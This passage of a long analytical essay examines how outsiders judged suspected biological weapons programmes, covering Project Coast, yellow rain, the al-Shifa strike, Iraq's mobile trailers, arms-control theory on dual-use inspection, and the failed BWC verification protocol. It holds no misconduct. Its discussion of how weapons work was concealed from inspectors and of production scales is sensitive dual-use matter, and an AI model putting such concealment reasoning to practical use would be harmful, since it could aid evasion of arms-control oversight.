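Project Coast was a secret South African military programme that ran from 1981 to 1995 and used private companies as cover. Rappert, Tandwa and Gould, in *Verification and Transparency*, give its main aims as defending the armed forces, developing chemical agents for use against protesters, and assassinating political activists.

Bale, in *South Africa's Project Coast*, reports that the armed forces paid the companies through "private" bank accounts opened for the purpose. The biological work centred on a company called Roodeplaat Research Laboratories and also drew on commercial firms and university laboratories. NTI's *South Africa Chemical Overview* describes networks of front companies, at home and abroad, that obtained materials. Their orders would have looked like ordinary commercial ones to a foreign supplier.

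Unlike Biopreparat's factories, these companies mainly had to hide who their customer was. Poisoning one person takes very little material, so the assassination work did not need large fermenters or tons of growth media, and inspectors using the method that exposed Al Hakam would probably have found nothing.

The American government apparently had enough information to know about the programme but did not press South Africa to end it until 1993, shortly before the first democratic election. Much of the public evidence emerged after the change of government, from the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's investigation in 1997 and 1998 and from the criminal trial of Wouter Basson, who had run the programme. Gould and Folb's *Project Coast* draws on the trial evidence to describe a programme that operated outside ordinary political, military and financial controls. The fronts must have hidden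 the work from many South African officials as well as from foreigners.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused Soviet-backed forces of using toxins against Hmong villagers in Laos and against Khmer Rouge fighters and villages in Cambodia. The State Department eventually listed about 400 attacks. Its evidence was accounts from refugees and soldiers, yellow spots and powders they handed in, and laboratory reports of trichothecenes, poisons that certain moulds make.

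In *The Yellow Rain Affair*, Meselson and Robinson (2008) reviewed this evidence using declassified papers. Both had argued against the charge in the 1980s, so they were not neutral, but much of their case rests on government laboratories' findings and American officials' own telegrams.

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down examined a sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries later examined at least 100 samples and found the same in every one. American officials fitted the pollen into their theory. One intelligence analyst called the agent a "very clever, clever mixture" and told reporters that the pollen would carry the poison into the lungs.

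Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, then found that the pollen came from plant families common in South-East Asia and that no two spots had the same mix, even on a single leaf, which a Soviet weapons factory was unlikely to have produced. Thomas Seeley, a Yale biologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, recognised from a description that the spots were bee droppings. In March 1984 he, Matthew Meselson and a Thai bee expert watched a swarm leave its nests near Chiang Mai, fly too high to be easily seen and cover an acre or more with yellow spots in a few minutes. Chinese villagers had mistaken similar showers for poison in 1976, until scientists from Nanjing traced them to bees.

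Bees could explain the samples but not the reported deaths. The evidence for the deaths was weak because of how the interviews had been done. A US Army team had talked only to refugees who said they had witnessed attacks, and had asked them leading questions. From 1983 to 1986 a joint team from the State and Defense Departments went back to some of the witnesses and looked for others who had been in the same places. One man who had claimed to have seen an attack "with his own eyes" now said that he had heard about it from others. A resistance leader had spent eight years on the mountain where most of the Laotian attacks had supposedly taken place, but had never seen one. The team's doctors investigated 36 suspected attacks in about seven months and could not confirm any of them.

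The toxin findings were no more reliable. Nearly all came from one university laboratory in Minnesota, which had worked with large amounts of the same toxins and could have contaminated the samples. The US Army's laboratory tested 251 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes. Neither it nor Porton Down could find them in the sample for which Minnesota had reported the highest level. A 1987 military intelligence report recorded positive results for 24 of 146 people whom the laboratory had tested only for comparison.

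The United States never withdrew the charge and was still repeating it in 1987 (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, *Yellow Rain*, 1987). Some specialists consider the matter open. Jonathan Tucker, quoted by FAS (2002), said the controversy was unresolved partly because so much American evidence remained secret, and he pointed to a declassified CIA estimate that the Soviet Union had turned similar agents into weapons. Leitenberg, however, says the Soviet Union never produced these toxins, and nobody has recovered a shell, bomb or rocket that contained them. The yellow material was bee droppings and the rest of the public case is very weak, though secret evidence may exist.

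In the 1980s the American government and Meselson disagreed about both the source of the Sverdlovsk outbreak and yellow rain. The government was right about Sverdlovsk and Meselson was right about yellow rain, so knowing who had made or doubted a charge was not much help in judging whether it was true.

### The factory in Khartoum

On 20 August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, in retaliation for the bombing of two US embassies in East Africa. *Clinton Bombs Sudanese Pharmaceutical Plant* (Karon, 2000) quotes President Bill Clinton as saying that the factory was associated with Osama bin Laden's network and helped to produce "materials for chemical weapons". In a commentary for CEPA, a Washington policy institute, James Lewis mistakenly writes that the suspected weapons were biological. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999), a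 report for a chemistry magazine, identifies the suspected substance as EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX.

The factory's owner, Salah Idris, and the Sudanese government denied that anyone had made or used EMPTA there. The only physical evidence against them was a soil sample, supposedly collected near the factory two months before the attack. Human Rights Watch (1998) pointed out that the sample could show at most that EMPTA had been present months earlier, not that the factory was serving a military purpose when the missiles hit it. The United States also cited intercepted communications, but it did not publish its evidence, let an independent laboratory test the soil or accept Sudan's call for a UN investigation, according to Human Rights Watch.

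Idris commissioned European laboratories to test samples from the ruins. They found that EMPTA breaks down quickly in Sudanese soil, with less than 2% recoverable after five days, whereas its breakdown product probably lasts for years. They detected neither in the samples. Idris had an obvious interest in this result, and clean samples cannot rule out contamination elsewhere. But EMPTA's rapid breakdown also casts doubt on the American account, because the original sample reportedly waited a month for analysis. Unless someone had preserved it carefully, nearly all the EMPTA should have gone by then.

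The New York Review of Books describes later court testimony by a witness, al-Fadl, as partial corroboration that bin Laden's al-Qaeda was involved in making chemical weapons in Khartoum. The testimony makes the American suspicion more reasonable, but it does not establish what this factory made, and the charge remains unproven. The strike killed one person and injured others, and Idris sued the United States.

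### The trailers of 2003

By 2002 American intelligence agencies were confident that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. They relied mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had supplied about 100 reports through a foreign intelligence service that would not let the Americans debrief him. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented Curveball's claims to the UN Security Council in February 2003, the month before the invasion. The idea had some basis, because Iraqi officials had discussed mobile production in 1987 before deciding to build Al Hakam, and had later deceived inspectors for four years.

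In April and May 2003 coalition forces took possession of two trailers fitted with tanks, pumps and gas cylinders. Iraqi officials said the trailers made hydrogen for artillery units' weather balloons. In *Iraqi Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Plants* (2003), the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency called the trailers the "strongest evidence to date" of a hidden programme. The agencies had some grounds for this, as Curveball recognised the equipment in photographs, experts could think of no legitimate use that would justify the expense, and early tests found chemicals that did not seem to fit hydrogen production. But they dismissed the hydrogen explanation, calling it a plausible cover story. When tests found no biological agent, they wrote that they had expected this because the Iraqis had probably cleaned the equipment.

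The Iraq Survey Group examined whether the trailers could have worked as germ factories. Its specialists found that the operators could not have sterilised the main tank, filled or emptied it completely, or monitored what was growing inside. Even a working tank of that size would have made only about 100 litres of concentrated agent a week, too little to fill one missile warhead. The pressure-relief valve, spark-resistant lights and aluminium residue suited a hydrogen generator. The manufacturer's contracts and test papers also described one, and the company had reported a hydrogen station for Iraq's December 2002 declaration to the UN.

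Later findings also discredited Curveball's wider story. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) interviewed more than 60 people who might have known about a mobile programme, and none confirmed it. At one site, walls two metres high blocked the route vehicles had supposedly used to enter the building. American analysts had learned of a wall there from satellite images in 2001 but speculated that Iraq might have built it to deceive them. A report that American contractors had replicated Curveball's design had also reassured analysts. According to Aftergood (2006), in *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs*, Leitenberg concluded that the contractors had apparently made only drawings.

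The CIA finally interviewed Curveball in March 2004, decided he had invented his account and withdrew it. The Arms Control Association reported that a presidential commission later found American intelligence "dead wrong" in almost all its pre-war judgements about Iraq's suspected weapons.

### Why some charges held up

The plausibility of a civilian explanation was a poor guide to its truth. Iraq lied when it said it had built its plant to make chicken feed, although the explanation sounded sensible and Iraq could show some of the feed. The explanations involving bee droppings and hydrogen for weather balloons were true, although the first sounded ridiculous and the second sounded like an excuse.

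It mattered much more whether the accusers had evidence that the accused could not control. Al Hakam's staff had stripped the plant before inspectors saw it, as Biopreparat's managers did at some of their institutes, but they could not alter foreign companies' sales records. UNSCOM's charge could also have failed if Iraq had produced the missing growth media or shown that hospitals had used them. The false and unproven charges depended heavily on one laboratory, one soil sample or one engineer, and American officials did not wait for independent checks.

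Analysts also found ways to make contrary evidence fit. They interpreted pollen as part of the weapon, a clean tank as one that had been decontaminated, and a wall as a deception. These explanations were possible, since weapons programmes do hide evidence, and an analyst who refused to consider concealment would have missed Al Hakam. But an innocent owner would also have a clean tank, so finding one should have made the CIA at least a little less confident.

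Curveball and Pasechnik both gave detailed technical descriptions. Pasechnik's account held up under direct questioning and later visits. The Americans who read Curveball's reports could not question him, and his account was already known to conflict with satellite images.

A record of cheating is also easy to misuse as evidence. The Soviet Union was breaking the BWC when the United States accused it over yellow rain, and Iraq had lied about Al Hakam. Both governments deserved close scrutiny, but their guilt in one matter did not prove other accusations against them. American analysts had badly underestimated Iraq's programme before the Gulf War, and they were so anxious not to repeat the mistake that they overestimated it in 2003.

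Comparisons like these leave out hidden programmes that nobody has found. Outsiders learned most about Biopreparat as the Soviet Union collapsed, about Al Hakam after Iraq lost a war and had to admit inspectors, and about Project Coast after apartheid ended. A government that hid its programme well and went through no such upheaval might never be found out, so the known cases probably make hidden programmes look easier to expose than they are. The comparisons also leave out suspicions that analysts investigated and quietly dropped. A handful of famous cases therefore cannot show how often such accusations are right or how many programmes have gone undetected.

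## Why civilian appearances reassure so little

An inspector at a suspected weapons plant has to work out what the equipment is for and persuade the owner to show enough of it. Political scientists have studied both problems, mostly for missiles, warships and nuclear reactors. Their theory explains well why a tour of a working civilian factory settles so little, but it explains less well why some Soviet sites opened to foreigners and others stayed shut.

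### What inspectors learn by accident

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom negotiate the outcome that an arms race would produce, which would save them both money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. A state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect wherever it liked, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because an inspector looking for banned weapons also learns other things, such as how well the site is guarded or how little ammunition is left.

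They set this out in a model in which one state might arm secretly while another watches it. An agreement deters cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is what the watched state expects to gain by cheating for one period. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth W, compared with V if the agreement collapses. The left-hand side is what the state expects to lose, the benefit S that the agreement creates multiplied by the chance that the other side finds out. The other side always finds out if the attempt succeeds, and if it fails, monitoring detects it with probability τ. The factor δ gives future gains and losses less weight than present ones.

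Better access raises τ, so the agreement will not hold below some minimum level of access. But access also improves the inspecting side's prospects in a war. Above some maximum, that side would do better to exploit what it had learned than to keep the agreement, so the other state would not allow that much access. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat.

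Two simplifying assumptions in Coe and Vaynman's model fit biological weapons badly. The first is that everyone learns immediately when a state has acquired new weapons. The Soviet military had biological weapons for years without any foreign government being able to prove it. The second is that monitoring may miss cheating but never makes an honest state look guilty. The Soviet inspectors who toured old American weapons plants in 1991 saw plenty that looked suspicious, as would anyone touring a large vaccine factory. Monitoring biology therefore requires more access than the model implies, and the extra access can produce false alarms.

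The historical evidence for the trade-off is good. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors most at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that both hid his weapons programmes and ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons, though it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman are less reliable on germ weapons, because they credit a defector with exposing the Iraqi programme when UN inspectors had already exposed it.

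Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces because inspectors would have seen what a navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers managed to limit only large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. In the 1980s the United States demanded the right to inspect Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept the same terms. American negotiators narrowed the demand to a single production plant. They also designed a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing details of permitted ones. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987.

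### Distinguishability and integration

Some technologies make this trade-off much worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) rates each technology on two features. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, which determines how closely anyone needs to look. Integration is how widely the technology is spread through the armed forces and the economy, which determines how much a close look would give away.

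One way to judge how distinguishable a military technology is from its civilian version is to ask whether the two look different, whether engineers develop them differently, whether their owners deploy them in different places or patterns, and how long it would take to convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to distinguish from a freighter because it has armour and large guns, is built by a specialised process, and would be very hard to make out of a freighter. Biopreparat's reserve factories, with their ordinary equipment and short conversion times, were hard to distinguish from civilian ones by all four criteria.

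Harris (2019) points out in *Dual Use Threats* that counting stocks is a poor way to control living agents, because a small seed culture can later be grown into a large supply. Most of these agents also exist in nature. An inspector can weigh a country's plutonium and ask where the missing kilograms went, but a missing vial of bacteria could have been taken to start an arsenal or simply misplaced.

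Integration depends on how many uses a technology has and how cheap it is to adopt. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of a treaty on armed drones. To check that a civilian drone factory was not making them, inspectors would have to see production lines that also revealed how the country built its other drones, where to bomb in a war, and how its companies made their best power systems. By contrast, inspectors at a uranium enrichment plant learn very little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

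The two features give four combinations:

| | Easy to tell military from civilian | Hard to tell military from civilian |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | *Permissive zone:* technology puts few obstacles in the way. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | *Detection problem:* a treaty needs close inspection, but states can tolerate it. Example: nuclear fuel production |
| **Many uses** | *Disclosure problem:* close inspection would reveal too much, but states can often manage without it. Examples: warships, aircraft | *Dead zone:* a treaty needs close inspection, and close inspection would reveal too much. Examples: cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons |

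### The record of 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested this scheme on every technology they could identify that modern states have used as a weapon or as a vehicle for weapons, from machine guns to cyber weapons. They found 24, which they counted as 29 episodes because some changed character over time. They left out components and general-purpose inventions such as semiconductors and electricity. Most of these would have fallen in the dead zone, and no treaty limits them, so including them would have made the theory look better supported than it is.

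The best examples are technologies that moved from one zone to another. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, but the talks failed because the Americans wanted extensive inspections and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

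Military and civilian space technology became harder to tell apart. The first satellites did only a few jobs, and American analysts could usually tell what each was for. By the 1980s armies and businesses both relied on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with one to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that the inspections required would risk disclosing too much.

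The researchers judged that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support the theory, one moderately supports it, five are neutral and none contradicts it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers also scored the technologies and outcomes themselves, and the theory predicts only "modest" prospects in two of its four zones. The failed missile freeze and the successful nuclear inspection system both count as strong support for the same prediction. The dead zone, where the theory makes its boldest claim, has only five episodes. One of them is motor vehicles, for which the researchers record no agreement and no sign that anyone considered one.

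Coe and Vaynman attribute the breakthrough on missiles to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe say that satellites had little to do with it and that the rockets themselves had become easier to tell apart. Both changes happened at about the same time, so the history allows either reading, and Vaynman is an author of both papers. It still seems that states have found it much easier to limit things they can recognise from a distance.

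### A treaty in the dead zone

Biology is hard for the theory to explain, because the BWC exists even though the theory predicts that agreements in the dead zone will be nearly impossible. Vaynman and Volpe divide the history of biotechnology at 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA. Before then, military work was hard to tell from civilian work, but the technology had few uses. The Geneva Protocol fits this period well, because it banned use and other countries had some chance of noticing a breach. After 1953, biotechnology spread through medicine, farming and industry, while the weapons stayed with small, isolated military units.

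The researchers count the BWC as moderate support for their argument because it has no means of verification. In their view, the treaty was possible because Washington saw little military value in germ weapons and assumed that Moscow had little reason to cheat. They suggest that having no treaty might have been better, and Volpe repeats this in an essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024). This seems too pessimistic, because the men who promoted the expansion of the Soviet weapons programme had their own reasons for wanting it, and without the treaty Britain and the United States would have had no rule to accuse Moscow of breaking in 1990.

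Chemical weapons get the same scores as modern biological weapons: hard to distinguish, isolated within the armed forces and widespread in the civilian economy. Yet the 1993 chemical weapons treaty has intrusive inspections, and Vaynman and Volpe place chemicals in the zone where inspection is tolerable. They explain that by the 1990s the chemical industry was mature, heavily regulated and had few valuable secrets, whereas biotechnology companies were guarding new discoveries and fought inspection. Pfizer's alarm at the 1994 visits fits this explanation. But it means that the two scores cannot predict the outcome without a judgment of how much an industry has to hide.

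Commercial secrecy helps to explain why later attempts to add verification to the BWC failed, but it explains little about why the original treaty had none. Negotiators finished the treaty by the end of 1971, before there was much of a biotechnology industry to protect. By the researchers' account, biotechnology's uses multiplied only after 1973, when scientists developed a practical way to recombine DNA. The negotiators left out inspections largely because the Soviet Union would have found them unacceptable.

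### How far a visit should change an inspector's mind

Distinguishability can be put in terms of probability. A finding is useful to an inspector only if it would be more likely at a cheat's site than at an honest one, or the reverse. The standard way to calculate this is Bayes' rule, which gives the revised probability of cheating as

(0.10 × a) ÷ (0.10 × a + 0.90 × b)

where the inspector starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the site's owner is cheating, a is the chance of the finding if the owner is cheating, and b is the chance of the same finding if the owner is honest. All the numbers in this example are invented, and each row of the table starts again from 10%.

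| Finding | Chance if cheating | Chance if honest | Probability of cheating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large fermenters | 90% | 80% | about 11% |
| Hardened hall with a weapons-filling bay | 50% | 1% | about 85% |
| Nothing suspicious, after long notice | 80% | 95% | about 9% |

If 100 of 1,000 sites belonged to cheats and 900 to honest owners, large fermenters would turn up at 90 of the cheats' sites and 720 of the honest ones. Only 90 of the 810 sites with fermenters, or 11%, would therefore belong to cheats. The hall and filling bay would turn up at 50 of the cheats' sites and nine of the honest ones, so 50 of those 59 sites, or about 85%, would belong to cheats.

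A clean visit is the finding closest to what a host like Biopreparat hoped to provide. Most honest owners would pass, but so would most cheats who had weeks to prepare, so passing lowers the probability that the owner is cheating only from 10% to about 9%. If the inspectors see large fermenters but nothing else of interest, and the two findings are independent, the probability ends up at 9.5%. If the inspectors arrived without warning and only 20% of cheats could pass, a clean visit would lower the probability to about 2%. Surprise visits therefore also benefit honest owners, because passing one is stronger evidence of innocence.

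The result for the filling bay depends heavily on the assumption that only 1% of honest sites would have one. If a country hardened many of its factories against air raids, and the bay was an empty room of about the right size, perhaps 20% of honest sites would have something similar. The probability of cheating would then be only about 22%. Finding the same bay at five plants would not be five times as informative if one ministry had built them all to a standard design. An inspector therefore needs to know what honest factories in that country look like.

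The estimate also depends on the starting figure. After finding the hall and bay, someone who began at 1% would put the chance of cheating at about 34%, and someone who began at 50% would put it at 98%. There is little data for choosing a starting figure. In a study cited by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the weapons historian Seth Carus examined the 44 countries suspected of seeking biological weapons since 1915. He concluded that 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. This suggests that suspicions are right about half the time, but the count leaves out any country that nobody suspected.

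Owners have the most reason to close the rooms where an inspector would learn the most. They can freely show the fermenters, which prove almost nothing. An honest company will ask to keep some rooms locked, perhaps to protect a new process, and a weapons producer will ask the same to hide its filling bay.

### Politics and the limits of the theory

Vaynman and Volpe say only that technology matters when everything else is equal. In the Soviet case, politics seems to have mattered more. American inspectors got into Stepnogorsk only after it came under Kazakhstan's control, though biotechnology was no easier to inspect than before.

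Access in Russia was also the reverse of what the theory would suggest. Vaynman and Volpe score biological weapons as isolated within the armed forces, so inspecting a military germ institute should have revealed little about tanks or missiles, while civilian biotechnology should have been the sensitive part. But foreigners visited Biopreparat's civilian institutes and factories and never entered the military ones. The most likely reason is that the secret in the military institutes was the violation itself. The theory is about why states that might be willing to comply still refuse inspection. A state that is already cheating refuses in order to hide the violation, and it can give the same excuses as an honest state.

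Leaders can also change their minds about how dangerous inspections are, even when the weapons and factories stay the same. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet political leaders came to accept missile inspections in the 1980s partly because they decided that their generals were protecting waste and incompetence more than military strength. The same leaders never insisted on inspections of the biological institutes.

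Some critics doubt that any form of inspection can overcome hostility between states. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, ridicules the idea that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. It also complains that Washington avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiating process. In 1975, for example, Washington decided to keep quiet about Soviet plants, partly for the sake of détente. But an analysis in War on the Rocks finds that states have agreed on arms control in tense periods as well as calmer ones, so hostility cannot fully explain why arms control fails.

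Vaynman has since given politics a larger role in her explanation of arms control. *Enemies in Agreement*, New Books Network's summary of her 2026 book, says that leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible by creating uncertainty about what a rival will do. The Soviet Union had plenty of both in 1990 and 1991. They helped produce the first visits, but they also weakened the leaders who would have had to make the generals cooperate.

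### Judging intent by other signs

If observers can learn little about a programme's purpose from its equipment, they might look instead at its military doctrine, secrecy and organisation. In another Nuclear Threat Initiative essay, Nathan Paxton explains why equipment alone is not enough. American companies make large quantities of botulinum toxin, mainly for cosmetic and medical use. Iran makes it too, and many Iranians have cosmetic procedures, but American officials are probably more suspicious of Iran's supply because they judge the two countries mostly by what they already believe about them.

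Failure to find a military doctrine for biological weapons would have been poor evidence that the Soviet Union had no programme. Doctrine should be more revealing, since an army that means to use a weapon has to train people and write instructions. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, list special units, exercises and doctrinal documents among the signs that a large military programme can leave. Yet the Soviet programme was the largest of all, and outsiders have found so little about its doctrine that historians question whether a battlefield doctrine existed.

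Secrecy is ambiguous evidence of a weapons programme, as Iraq showed. Drug companies keep outsiders away from new products, and Soviet officials classified many harmless things. Secrecy is stronger evidence when the cover story doesn't explain it. A pesticide company might hide its formulas, but it has no obvious need to employ army officers in civilian clothes or put a general in charge of its budget.

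Biopreparat's organisation was the best clue to its purpose. It had military funding and command, which an ordinary drug company would have had no reason for, whatever its fermenters looked like. These are the same kind of evidence as the filling bay in the invented example, but outsiders could learn about them only from someone inside or from stolen papers. Paxton takes a similar view of human sources in general, calling them the most useful guide to intent, though unreliable and hard to corroborate.

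Paxton also thinks the ambiguity shrinks as a programme gets closer to a usable weapon, because there are many innocent reasons to grow a microbe but few to run field trials or filling lines. A state can therefore stay ambiguous by stopping early and keeping the option to go further, which scholars of nuclear weapons call hedging. Paxton knows of no evidence that any state has deliberately done this with biological weapons. The Soviet reserve factories looked to outsiders very much like hedging, but the government had already decided to have the weapons and was only postponing production.

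### Whether new biology drives states to arm

Cross and Carus think advances in civilian biology are unlikely to frighten states into starting weapons programmes, even though civilian and military biology are so hard to separate. They count only about two dozen countries with organised programmes since 1900, and never more than ten at once, with the peak in the late 1970s. Biology has advanced enormously since then, yet the number of known programmes has fallen. In April 2025 the US government said that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes, and expressed lesser concerns about Iran and China.

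They attribute the small numbers mainly to the weapons' lack of military value, and less to moral revulsion. Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War are the only large-scale use on record. Most programmes employed fewer than 100 people and never produced an effective weapon. States readily gave up weapons they considered nearly useless.

Cross and Carus acknowledge some of the argument's weak points, saying that the motives behind most programmes are unknown and that intelligence agencies can hardly detect small ones. Part of the apparent fall in the number of programmes since the 1970s may therefore be due to outsiders detecting fewer of them. The Soviet Union is also a very large exception to the claim that states find these weapons useless.

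This account of how programmes begin does fit the Soviet case. Influential scientific advisers with only vague military ideas promoted germ weapons in Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, and in some programmes the search for a military purpose began only after the work had started. In the American case, poor intelligence about Germany served to justify a programme that its supporters already wanted. Ovchinnikov promoted germ weapons in Moscow in much the same way thirty years later, with gene-splicing as his selling point.

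## What states did with the lesson

The record only partly supports the common claim that Biopreparat taught governments to distrust civilian biology. If it had, they should afterwards have pushed for inspections of civilian sites, or at least suspected them. But governments that knew the same facts about the Soviet programme disagreed about inspections, and the United States, which blocked them in 2001, was also protecting its own drug companies and secret defence research.

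### Ten years of work on a protocol

The parties to the BWC took up verification in September 1991, eight months after the first foreign visit to Biopreparat and before Moscow had admitted anything. They asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to judge possible measures on scientific and technical grounds alone. By September 1993 the experts had assessed 21 measures, from reviewing scientific journals and satellite images to taking samples, interviewing staff and keeping monitors permanently at a site. They concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could make parties more confident that others were complying, though they did not promise that these would catch a determined violator.

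A second body, the Ad Hoc Group, began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995. In March 2001 its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, circulated a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required parties to declare their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and some other sites. A new international organisation would have sent small teams to declared sites chosen at random, and could have investigated a suspected breach if its executive council agreed.

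Several Biopreparat sites would have met these criteria. A false declaration would have been a breach in itself, and much easier to prove than hostile intent. But the host of a random visit would have known about it well in advance and controlled what the visitors saw. Biopreparat's managers had coped with much the same conditions in 1991.

Negotiators were still arguing over other parts of the text in 2001. Russia wanted lists of agents and threshold quantities. Western delegations resisted because a state could have claimed that any amount below the threshold was legal, and the seed culture needed to start production weighs almost nothing. Iran, China and several other countries wanted relief from the export controls of the Australia Group, an informal group of mostly Western suppliers that had extended its rules to biological equipment in the early 1990s.

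### Why Washington said no

On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that his government could not accept the draft protocol, even if it were redrafted. He said it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Other delegations saw little point in continuing without the United States. On the last day of a review conference in December, the Americans tried to end the group's mandate, and the delegates suspended the conference for a year to keep it from collapsing.

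The Soviet case shaped Mahley's first objection more than his others. Anyone in Washington who had followed the visits to Obolensk and Omutninsk had good reason to doubt that a short, announced tour would expose a weapons programme. But American intelligence analysts had already expressed this doubt in 1984, so the visits of the 1990s only confirmed it.

Britain had almost the same information as the United States. British officials had debriefed Pasechnik and joined every visit, and a British company had hosted a Russian team. British diplomats still worked for the protocol to the end, which suggests that the Soviet case was not clear evidence against inspections. President Bill Clinton's administration had also kept negotiating with full knowledge of Biopreparat, although its agencies were divided and it resisted routine visits.

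Commercial secrecy probably explains much of that resistance. The United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry, and Pfizer's unhappy experience in 1994 had alarmed the other companies in it. The drug companies' trade association opposed routine visits, and American negotiators spent years trying to limit them. Earlier American demands had therefore caused part of the weakness that Mahley complained of in 2001.

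George W. Bush's administration also disliked treaties of this kind. In the same year, it rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and gave notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. This dislike helps explain why it offered no amendments and tried to shut the negotiations down. It explains the objections themselves less well, because Mahley had been making similar ones as a negotiator under Clinton.

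Only the doubt about whether inspections work depends on the Soviet case. The United States could have addressed that doubt by asking for stronger inspections, but it did not, most likely because they would also have applied to American companies and military laboratories.

### Three American projects

On 4 September 2001, six weeks after Mahley's speech, *The New York Times* described three secret American biodefence projects:

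- The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live agent, to learn how well it would work.
- A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment on the open market. It wanted to know whether anyone would notice the purchases and whether such a plant gave off any detectable sign of its purpose. The plant made only harmless microbes.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce an altered strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine still protected against it.

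The government had not mentioned the projects in the annual declarations that BWC parties exchange. According to the newspaper, officials said the need to keep such work secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. This is the best evidence that biodefence mattered to the decision, though it comes from officials speaking to reporters, not from government documents.

The bomblet was the hardest of the three projects to defend legally, because Article I's separate clause on weapons and means of delivery does not mention defence. Government lawyers disagreed about whether a model built for testing counted as a weapon. The Bush administration said all three projects were defensive.

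The American explanation was very probably true. But General Yevstigneyev had given the same explanation for copies of American bomblets built by a workshop at Sverdlovsk, and few people in Washington believed him. If the visitors of 1991 had found a hidden germ factory at Obolensk, and their hosts had said they only wanted to see whether an enemy could build one, the visitors would have dismissed this as another absurd cover story. The American projects were much smaller than anything at Biopreparat, and no evidence links them to a plan to arm, but a foreign analyst could not have learned either fact from the equipment.

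A few weeks later someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, though some specialists dispute this. Congress responded with much tighter rules on who could hold dangerous microbes, in universities and companies as well as government laboratories. These rules are the clearest case of an American government treating ordinary biology as a threat, but they came from fear of terrorists and rogue employees rather than of another Biopreparat.

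### The argument for inspections

Many arms-control specialists think the Soviet case strengthens the argument for verification. Leitenberg, for one, says the Soviet Union was able to cheat for so long because there was no verification. A Western government that suspected the pesticide factory at Omutninsk could not even demand a written account of it. With a right to ask, it could have collected answers and compared them with one another, with trade records and with émigrés' reports. UN inspectors caught Iraq cheating in much this way.

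A state that cheats under inspection must also work to look innocent. Biopreparat's managers tried hard to do so in 1991 and still made a poor impression on inspectors. The extra work would not have stopped a government as determined as the Soviet one, but it might have made the programme smaller and slower.

Inspectors under the 2001 draft protocol could not have counted on a defector like Pasechnik to guide them, or on a host country defeated in war, as Iraq was. The evidence supports inspections backed by good intelligence and the right to go beyond a prepared tour. The protocol offered less than that, and neither Washington nor Moscow would have accepted inspections that intrusive.

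Others argue that pressure on violators works better than new procedures. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* recalls that the United States refused to conclude further agreements on strategic arms and defences until Moscow corrected a radar station that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 1990 American officials reported that their "uncompromising demand" for compliance was producing results, and that Moscow had begun to offer more details about the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The radar case supports the argument, because Moscow did give way, but the Sverdlovsk case does not, because Soviet officials had privately decided only weeks before to keep blaming natural causes, and Biopreparat was still at work. Pressure seems to require a violation that the accuser can point to, such as a radar station that satellites can photograph.

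### Russia's charges against public-health laboratories

In March 2022, less than two weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States had paid for work there since 2005, through the same threat-reduction programme that dismantled Stepnogorsk. The United States said it had supported 46 laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites, which track diseases in people and animals. Some had belonged to the Soviet anti-plague network.

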